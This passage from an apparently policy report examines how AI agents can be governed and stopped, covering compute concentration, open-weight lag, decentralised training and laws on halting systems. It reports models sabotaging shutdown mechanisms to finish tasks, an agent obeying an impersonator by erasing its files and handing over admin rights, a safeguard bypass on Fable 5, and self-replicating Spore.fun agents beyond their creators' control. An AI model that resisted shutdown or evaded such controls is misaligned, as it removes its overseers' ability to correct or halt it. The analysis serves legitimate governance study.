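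The test is fair only if the scores exclude the shutdown. Otherwise, an agent with nine four-hour gaps between posts and one 44-hour gap would score 1.5 and appear to be under human influence. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 percent at the peak before the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the burst of activity afterwards. This rise is hard to reconcile with human-directed accounts returning first, unless many scheduled agents followed soon after.

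The reset also shows what can happen when agents need a person to renew their access. About three-quarters of the accounts that Li had originally classified as autonomous never reappeared in the two weeks of data. Some owners may not have noticed that their agents had stopped, and others may have lost interest once the site was no longer new. Without the same figure for human-directed accounts, we cannot tell how much of the loss the reset caused.

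Moltbook's operators intervened more deliberately against spam. Four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of one another, had produced 32 percent of all comments. After the operators acted, the accounts' share fell to 0.5 percent. This supports the argument for steering through hosts, although the case was easy because so few accounts produced so much of the activity. The data also cover only two weeks, too short a period to show whether the spammers later returned under other names.

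Li traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, one followed from the site's design, and one was mixed. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence for the sceptics' view that AI systems organise themselves in ways outsiders can't control.

The agents also interacted much less than the screenshots suggested. Nearly 94 percent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents rarely engaged with those that had engaged with them. The tipping experiments depended on agents meeting repeatedly and gaining by agreeing. Moltbook gave its agents little reason to agree, so a committed minority there might post constantly without changing what most agents did.

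Human influence on a conversation also faded quickly. Li's estimates imply that the distinctive features of a thread started by a person fell to about 30 percent of their original strength after one level of replies, and to about 9 percent after two. These features faded a little more slowly in threads started by autonomous agents. Anyone who wanted to steer discussion on Moltbook would probably have had to keep posting, or persuade the operators to change the site. Posts that followed the site's own suggestions received 4.9 times as much engagement as other posts, though this might be partly because the suggested topics were more popular anyway.

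One company still controls all of Moltbook. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), a later study of the network.

### From small groups to a public ecosystem

The most effective interventions relied on control of the agents' surroundings. The experimenters could fine every firm or fill the treasury, and Moltbook's operators could act against an account anywhere on the site. Nobody has that kind of control over hinge suppliers that trade by email. Identifiers and bonds for agents could provide some of it, but the experimenters assumed these were already in place.

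Small groups tend to contain unusually similar agents. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. In another, agents competing for limited bandwidth submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Similarity makes the effect of an intervention easier to predict, because what works on one agent will often work on the rest. But if the agents all find the same way around a rule, the rule can fail across the whole group at once.

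A public ecosystem is more varied, since its agents have different owners, instructions and histories. It may still be less varied than it looks, because most leading products depend on three families of models. The tipping thresholds ranged from zero to two-thirds of the group, depending on the model and the letter, so averaging them won't give the threshold for a mixed group. The market experiment did mix models, but with only two agents at a time.

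Newer models might also respond differently. Anthropic tested how well a model chose between options when one of its four sources sometimes lied. When that source lied most often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. A model that is better at spotting unreliable sources might resist some attempts to manipulate a group. That skill is less useful against a committed minority promoting a convention, because conventions aren't true or false.

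So far, regulators have little reason to rely on AI agents to report one another, though such reports would reduce the need to watch every transaction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others during the attack on Hugging Face. Agents might behave differently if they had a trusted way to report problems and a reason to use it.

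It is also unclear how long the effects would last. The market experiment compared runs with and without penalties, but did not test whether collusion would return if the penalties were removed partway through a run. If it did, a regulator would have to monitor the market for as long as the agents traded there.

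## Whether control of compute and weights will stay concentrated

A control point can only stop the systems that pass through it. Suppose each harmful agent produces R others on average, by copying itself or passing on its methods. If a control point blocks a share p of the new agents, each agent leaves an average of R(1 − p) successors. The population shrinks if this is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

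If each agent would leave R successors without any blocking, and a group of cloud companies blocks 80 percent of them, the outcome depends on R. When R is 3, each agent leaves 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 successors, and a chain that starts with one agent averages about 2.5 agents in total before it ends. When R is 6, each agent leaves 1.2 successors, and the population is about six times as large after ten rounds. Stopping growth requires blocking a share of successors greater than 1 − 1/R.

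| R | Successors at 80% coverage | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 90% |

The formula assumes even mixing, so every new agent has the same 80 percent chance of landing somewhere the companies can block it. Real agents would probably cluster, because someone who runs a harmful agent on a machine outside the companies' reach will tend to put its copies on similar machines. If nine in ten of its successors also land out of reach, an R of 3 gives 2.7 unblocked successors instead of 0.6, even though the companies still cover 80 percent of all machines. Nobody has measured R for AI agents, so we can't use the formula to tell whether present coverage is enough, but it does show why a small share of uncovered machines can matter.

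### Why removing hubs works better

Covering a few well-connected places can do more than covering the same number at random. Suppose 100 machines exchange files over randomly arranged connections. Ninety machines have two connections each, ten hubs have 20 each, and a harmful agent copies itself along every connection it finds. The hubs have 200 of the 380 connection ends, so a connection leads to a hub more than half the time, and from there the agent can spread along 19 other connections. On average, each step opens about 10.5 new connections.

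Removing ten machines at random cuts that to about 9.4, and the agent keeps spreading. If the ten hubs are removed instead, an agent arriving at one of the remaining machines has only one onward connection, with a 47 percent chance of leading to a machine that is still there, so the agent soon dies out. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási reported in 2000 that networks with a few large hubs survive random failures well but break into disconnected pieces when the hubs are targeted.

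Large cloud companies, the three leading model families and the main sites for downloading models all act like hubs. This helps governance only as long as harmful systems pass through these hubs, which also carry most of the useful traffic.

### Who has the chips

Much of the evidence on chips suggests that control of compute will stay concentrated. Five US companies' share of the world's AI compute had risen to 71 percent by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

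If the US government could block harmful agents on every machine in the country, and agents mixed evenly, 72 percent coverage would stop spread for any R below about 3.6. If hosts recognised only nine in ten harmful agents, coverage would fall to 65 percent and the limit to about 2.8. Ownership figures give an upper bound on coverage because a chip's owner may not know what a customer is doing with it. The figures are also incomplete, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to unnamed "other" owners and leaves out smuggled chips.

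Newcomers would have to keep up with very fast growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A government that bought the same amount of compute every quarter would see its share of new capacity halve in about nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

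Developing the newest models has become correspondingly expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training and half to serving users. Most of the research half probably went to experiments, since Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 experiments used more of OpenAI's research compute than final training runs did. A competitor that learns from published work which experiments succeeded may therefore be able to build a similar model for much less.

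Chips designed outside the United States have done little so far to reduce the concentration of compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

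### Chips that reach China anyway

Smuggling weakens these controls more than the known court cases suggest. The $160 million case involved roughly 5,000 chips, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring because they used different evidence, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling stays hidden, and Epoch AI's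 assumed detection rate runs from 10 to 80 percent.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. That is a serious failure for a policy meant to keep advanced chips out of China, but it would be a small gap in a rule meant to cover most of the world's agents, if agents mixed evenly. Chinese companies can also generally rent chips in foreign data centres without breaking US rules, though the foreign host can still suspend their access.

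### How long a lead in capability lasts

Control of models is eroding faster than control of chips. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones come from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability index, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What the tests measured in 2026 | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
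|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, October | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, which suggests open models were catching up. But Epoch AI's estimate for general capability was about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the latest one. The gap may also be wider on private tests, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

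A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the best models improve quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. CAISI and its British counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on cyber attacks. However, its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with such attacks.

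A model that is behind the leading models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI asked GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim.

### Why followers can catch up cheaply

Epoch AI's figures for training compute help to explain the short lag. Some are rough, especially those for closed models.

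| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, released half a year after Grok 4, scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute. Both open models used less training compute than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

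The cost of running a model with a given level of capability has fallen too. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

A follower can save still more by distillation, which means training its model on another model's answers. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at cyber attacks. That would make sense if the leading models refuse many dangerous questions, since a follower's model can't learn from answers they never give. A provider can limit distillation by watching for accounts that send huge numbers of questions, though a customer can spread the questions over many accounts.

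Stealing the weights would give the thief the whole model and immediately end the developer's exclusive control, however long the usual lag was. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could send over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Limiting the servers' outgoing connection to one megabit a second would stretch that to about three months, but a company that serves millions of customers can't easily run on such a slow connection.

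All these estimates of the lag depend on a few companies continuing to publish their weights. Many of the strongest open models come from China, where the six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some firms that publish weights withhold those of their best models. Alibaba, for example, has released many open-weight Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max on its own servers. If several other firms did the same, the lag would lengthen for future models, but people would still have the models they have now.

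### Why nobody can recall released weights

A car maker can recall a faulty model because each car has a registered owner and can't be copied. Downloaded weights are an ordinary file, which can be copied freely and has no registered owner. Suppose people have downloaded 100,000 copies and a recall somehow deletes 99.9 percent of them. A hundred copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

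The file also changes as it spreads. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) describe how, within days of a release, users compress the weights to fit smaller machines, merge them with other models or train away the safeguards. Software that recognises the original file may not recognise these versions. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, many of them modified versions of others.

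Removing a model from Hugging Face would still reduce casual use, because most people won't search for a copy elsewhere. But it wouldn't give a regulator control over people who already have the file, including anyone determined enough to have saved it. A closed model can become open later, but a developer can't reverse an open release, so a regulator's coverage of any particular model tends to fall over time.

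Official oversight can have similar gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary review examines some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open-source ones.

### Running a million agents

Running a model on a large scale takes a lot of hardware as well as the weights. The eight-chip units described by Sastry and colleagues draw 10.2 kilowatts each. If one unit could run 100 capable agents at once, a figure chosen only for illustration, a million agents would need 10,000 units, with 80,000 chips and about 102 megawatts. Only a large data centre, or several smaller ones, could house them, and the data centres' owners would be easy to find.

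Many users of open-weight models rent computing power instead of buying hardware. The big cloud companies offer these models alongside those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they can suspend a customer who runs one on their servers, even though the model's developer no longer controls how it is used.

This protection is weaker against small operations and shrinks over time. One harmful agent may need only a single unit, or a home computer if a small model is good enough. Criminals could also spread a large operation over thousands of other people's machines. If the number of chips needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, which is close to Ball's estimate of the fall in cost, the million agents would need 800 chips after two years. Those chips would draw about a megawatt, and a medium-sized company could house them.

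### Training over the internet

Training the best models still takes many chips working closely together, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. Some projects have begun to train models on scattered machines instead, and Hu and Rong name two. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 improved a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. Anyone could contribute machines. This kind of training is comparatively easy to divide, since each machine can attempt tasks separately. Covenant-72B is more ambitious because its participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch over the public internet, without needing to trust one another.

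By a rough calculation, Covenant-72B used far less compute than frontier models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If Covenant-72B was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, once a standard ratio, its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5, a hundredth of its figure for GPT-5 and one eight-hundredth of its figure for Grok 4. Many recent models are trained on far more text per parameter, so the true number could be several times higher. Even so, decentralised training doesn't yet threaten control of the newest models. But matching an older model takes followers less and less compute, so decentralised training could eventually reproduce older capabilities that are still dangerous.

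Sharing a training run among many participants would also remove one way of stopping it. A cloud company can stop a run by suspending the customer's account, but participants in a shared run can only withdraw their own machines. Hu and Rong borrow the term "No-Off Problem" for this.

### Orders that reach nobody

Most AI laws assume that a regulator can find the person or company responsible for a system and order them to change it. Hu and Rong argue that this assumption can fail even when no part of the system is fully decentralised. They divide AI systems into six layers, and the last column of the table adds the difficulty an authority would face at each one.

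| Layer | Centralised | Decentralised | Difficulty for an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer keeps them | Altered copies circulate | The developer can't reach the copies |
| Training | One company's cluster | Machines across the internet | No participant can halt it alone |
| Compute | A cloud company | An open market in which anyone can rent out chips | The owner may not know what is running |
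| Agent software | The provider's product | Copies that users or agents rewrite | There are too many versions to approve |
| Identity | A named customer | An anonymous account | There is no name to put on the order |
| Ownership | One person or company | A vote among many holders, or fixed code | Nobody can change the system alone |

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, adapts it at home and puts it into a modified copy of a freely available agent program. They rent a machine through an open market, pay in cryptocurrency and never give their name. The machine has a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's administrator can't look into. The model's developer has no access to this copy, the program's developers don't know about it, and the machine's owner knows only that a customer is paying. A court could contact all of them and still not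 reach anyone who runs the agent.

Hu and Rong call this an accountability gap. They distinguish it from an incapacitation gap, in which the authorities know who is responsible but that person can't stop the system. Their example is Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments and runs as fixed code on the Ethereum network. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the code kept running.

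Hu and Rong think both gaps appear in Spore.fun, an experiment with AI agents that issue their own cryptocurrency and pay for their own computing. When the market value of an agent's currency passes a threshold, the agent produces offspring with small random changes in behaviour. The system has reached five generations. Drawing on their own earlier study, Hu and Rong say its creators can't inspect the agents, take their money or shut them down.

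Even so, some people can still act against the agents. The owner of the machine an agent runs on can unplug it, though the agent may be able to move to another machine. The agents also depend on people buying their currency, since without income they can't pay for computing. Tornado Cash is a useful precedent for control, even though its code couldn't be stopped. Sanctions sharply reduced the money flowing through it because the companies that connected users to the service obeyed them. Acting against these hubs worked, even though acting against the founder did not.

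Activity can move to escape restrictions. Hu and Rong note that bitcoin miners went to more permissive countries after China banned mining in 2021. They therefore propose building limits into the shared infrastructure that agents use, such as caps on how much computing an agent can buy. Such a limit works even if nobody knows who runs the agent. But it covers only the agents that use that infrastructure, and someone has to persuade or compel the infrastructure's builders to include it.

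### New capabilities and old ones

The evidence about concentration looks contradictory unless we distinguish between different kinds of control over AI. Based on current averages, a capability moves through three stages after it first appears in a closed model.

| Time since it appeared | Who can use it | What an authority can control |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 months, or up to 7 for cyber tasks | The developer and its customers | Nearly all use, through the developer and its hosts |
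| After that | Anyone who can buy or rent suitable servers | Large-scale use in known data centres |
| After about a year | Many people with a good home computer | Little of the use, though defenders can still limit the harm |

The timing will vary. A small model may run on home computers before it matches frontier models in every skill, and theft of a model's weights could bypass the first stage.

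The value of the first stage depends on whether the danger is relative or absolute. If a bank's defenders have the newest model and the attackers have one six months older, the defenders may keep their advantage indefinitely, provided they can use the model to fix weaknesses in time. Concentration helps them for as long as the lag lasts. But if any model above a certain level can help someone make a weapon, the existence of better models makes no difference. Controlling the newest models then delays the danger by some months, and the value of the delay depends on how people use the time.

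For the Firefox attacks, the delay is already over, because anyone can download the model that produced them. Restricting a newer model would not protect Firefox users, but Firefox's developers could do so by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

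## Who has stopped deployed AI systems, and with what authority

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable public model from every customer, three days after releasing it. The order was an export control, like those that restrict sales of AI chips to China.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic had released the model in two forms. Mythos 5, which lacked some safeguards, went only to a small group of computer-security teams and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, available to the public from 9 June, was the same model with classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passed them to a weaker model.

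According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government directed the company to suspend access to Mythos and Fable by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had loosened the restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass that had worried officials.

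By October the government had still not published the directive, its legal basis or any specific finding about national security. According to Perez, the government's stated reason was that someone had demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without bypassing any safeguards. It also argued that no provider can yet build safeguards that nobody can get round, so applying the same standard to every provider would stop nearly all new releases.

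The government also has a reasonable case, though officials haven't made it in public. Fable was Mythos with classifiers in front of it, so a broad bypass would have given the public abilities that Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic expected someone to find such a bypass eventually, and a narrow one might have been an early sign of it. But if rival models could do the same things, suspending Fable removed little danger. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence.

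The halt was fast but imprecise. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, while the return to full service took 19 days. A bypass works just as well for an American, so an order that covered only foreigners would have left the danger in place at home while locking out foreign security teams. Anthropic closed that gap by withdrawing the models from everyone, which also cut off every legitimate user. The classifier that ended the suspension was much narrower. An order to build it by a deadline might have been enough, though people could have kept using the bypass in the meantime.

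Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would make it easier to apply a similar order only to the people it covers, but providers would have to collect more personal information about everyone.

The legal authority came from another field. An executive order signed a week earlier had set up only voluntary arrangements for examining new models, and it stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest. The government had requested the delay under voluntary agreements. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

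### Four questions about a stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks the phrase "kill switch" hides most of what stopping an AI system requires. He asks what someone can halt, who may halt it, what evidence is enough to justify halting it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. It has a marked stop button, anyone may press it, a trapped rider is easy to see, and the danger is obvious without training. Even so, when a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

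Deciding what to halt is difficult with an AI agent, because the model may not obey an instruction to stop. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which ranks above the user's messages. But whatever the model writes, an operator can cancel the passwords of the software that carries out its instructions, or cut that software's connection. Perez concludes that the law should require controls like these, which the agent can't alter, rather than rely on the model to obey.

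The opposite danger is an agent that obeys the wrong person. A stranger once changed his display name to that of an agent's owner, and the agent then erased its files, gave him its administrator rights and shut down for him. Whoever receives a stop order therefore needs a way to check who sent it and whether that person has the authority to give it.

The developer usually knows most about what a model can do, and also loses most if someone stops it. A hospital or bank that uses the model may notice the harm first, but it can't inspect the model, so it depends on the developer to explain what went wrong. Airlines have engineers who can challenge a manufacturer's account, and independent investigators look into crashes, but AI has very few equivalents of either so far.

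### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the law had already settled these questions. Flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator followed on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so on 13 March. The FAA's order took effect immediately, but planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

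The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause, and set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban 20 months later, in November 2020, and published the changes that every plane needed before it could fly again. The return also required new pilot training and a new review of the design.

| Question | Boeing 737 MAX | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What was halted? | Every aircraft of the type flown by US airlines or in US airspace | Hosted access to both models, worldwide |
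| Who had the authority? | The FAA, under a statute on aviation emergencies | The Commerce Department, on a legal basis it did not publish |
| What was the evidence? | Two crashes | A demonstrated bypass, with no harm shown |
| Whose knowledge counted? | Regulators', drawing on crash evidence and the manufacturer | Disputed between the government and Anthropic |
| What allowed a return? | A published list of required changes | A new classifier, which the government checked |

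The FAA could act within days partly because its order did not have to settle who was to blame. The agency needed enough evidence to justify a temporary ban, and it could demand stronger evidence before lifting the ban. Using these two standards makes sense for AI as well, provided the authority has to keep looking for the cause. Otherwise a temporary stop based on weak evidence could continue only because nobody has proved the system safe.

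The comparison holds only for models that developers keep on servers they control, as Anthropic did with Fable, because no regulator can halt the use of weights that people have already downloaded.

A regulator can also order restrictions on a system without grounding it. When the US road-safety agency recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, Tesla added warnings and restrictions for drivers through a software update, and the cars stayed on the road. The agency could do this because a single company could change all the cars at once.

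Courts sometimes reject shutdown orders that are too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the ban with another that had the same effect, and an appeal court later held that the judge's order had applied only to the original. A regulator that halts every AI model of a certain kind because one has failed could face the same objection, but the government may be able to respond with a new order.

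### What stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He began with 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental. No one stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 percent. The stops in the other 241 came about as follows.

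| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by the company responsible | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Companies that stopped AI systems mostly stopped their own. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was producing racist posts. California suspended the car company Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Platforms and cloud providers account for only about one stop in seven, although advocates of steering AI through the supply chain place much of their hope in them. They may be badly placed to help, or perhaps nobody asked them, and we can't tell which from the data.

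The 80 percent figure depends on what counts as a stop, and borderline incidents could reasonably be classified either way. Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so he records no stop for a shopping mall that took its security robots out of use within days of one hitting a child. But he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

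The database also leaves out many successful stops. A bank that halts a faulty agent before it does any damage has little reason to tell anyone. The figure therefore describes publicly reported failures and can't show how often people stop AI systems in general.

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the same 1,400 case files without seeing each other's answers. In 80 percent of incidents they agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60 percent they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match. The statistics Perez reports imply that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement on what stopped the system and 41 percent on feasibility. The models did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

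Perez resolved the disagreements by using his own judgment in the hardest cases, then applying rules he had fixed in advance, and finally choosing the answer less favourable to his argument. He also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed five, so agreement between the models does not guarantee that they are right. The main figure still seems fairly robust, because 83 percent of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop.

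### Whether law or technology was missing

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing means of stopping the system and didn't. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that either the legal authority or the technology was missing. The legal authority was missing in 506 of them.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
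|---|---|---|---|
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All harms involving agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row overlaps with the others. COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but courts kept using its scores for years, and no institution existed to review the program and withdraw it.

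The overall legal share depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told both models to treat deepfakes and other AI-made content spread through platforms as cases of missing law, because victims mainly lack a legal duty on someone to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 had counted as missing technology, the legal share would have fallen from 80 percent to 41 percent. That is an extreme test, since removal duties can help. For example, a US law of May 2025 requires platforms to take down intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. But the claim that law is usually what is missing applies mostly to harmful content and is much less secure for other AI systems.

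The result for agentic systems points the other way, and the coding rule hardly affects it. But it comes from only 35 incidents, and Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 cases in which technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. In a typical case, a car failed to recognise an obstacle in time. Despite this result, the provider of a hosted model can stop a purchasing agent that runs on it by closing the account.

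More autonomous systems were also stopped more often: 18 percent of non-agentic systems, 23 percent of those that assist a human decision and 32 percent of agentic ones. Perez doesn't claim to know why. One possible reason is that driverless cars need permits, which an agency can suspend, and chatbots usually don't. The incidents run only to May 2026, before the Fable suspension and the attack on Hugging Face. A system resisted being stopped in only two of the incidents.

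### Laws that require or allow a stop

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies written to govern AI. Seven contain binding stopping requirements, and they vary widely.

| Instrument | What it provides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A stop button for high-risk systems, a duty on users to suspend them, and official powers of recall | Duties on high-risk systems postponed |
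| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Emergency shutdown at an agency's request | In force |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Orders to end a breach of safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Suspension or recall after a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Duty to stop illegal content, and orders to suspend a service | In force since August 2023 |
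| China, measures on human-like AI services | Duty to limit or stop a service after discovering a major security threat | In force since July 2026 |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Withdrawal of a licence if the user removes the system's ability to label AI-made content | In force since August 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. The supplier must build this in. Organisations that use the system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. National authorities can demand a recall, which may include disabling the system, but they have no power to press the stop button themselves. The Act doesn't define a safe state. If an agent has already sent half of a company's payments, it isn't obvious whether reaching a safe state would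 mean freezing, finishing or reversing them.

Suppliers don't yet have to provide a stop button. National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and a provider that refuses may face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This provision comes closest to the Fable suspension, and it would have given such an order a public legal basis.

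In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown function to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build this function, so an agency could make a valid request to a company that doesn't have one. Because any central agency can make the request, no single agency has to prepare for an emergency. Korea's newer AI law adds a power to order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

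Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, who can also order a suspension. China's rules mainly concern illegal content and services that refuse to correct it. According to Perez, all seven instruments leave out much of what is needed to stop a system effectively, such as the order in which companies should act and the conditions for restarting it.

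The count of seven out of 40 somewhat understates what governments can do, because the survey excludes laws that aren't mainly about AI. It leaves out the export controls behind the Fable suspension and the vehicle rules that let California suspend driverless cars. Courts can also issue orders under general law, as they have done to take down networks of hijacked computers. But officials who rely on such laws have to find one that fits the case, and the fit can be poor, as it was with the Fable order.

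### The AI Kill Switch Act

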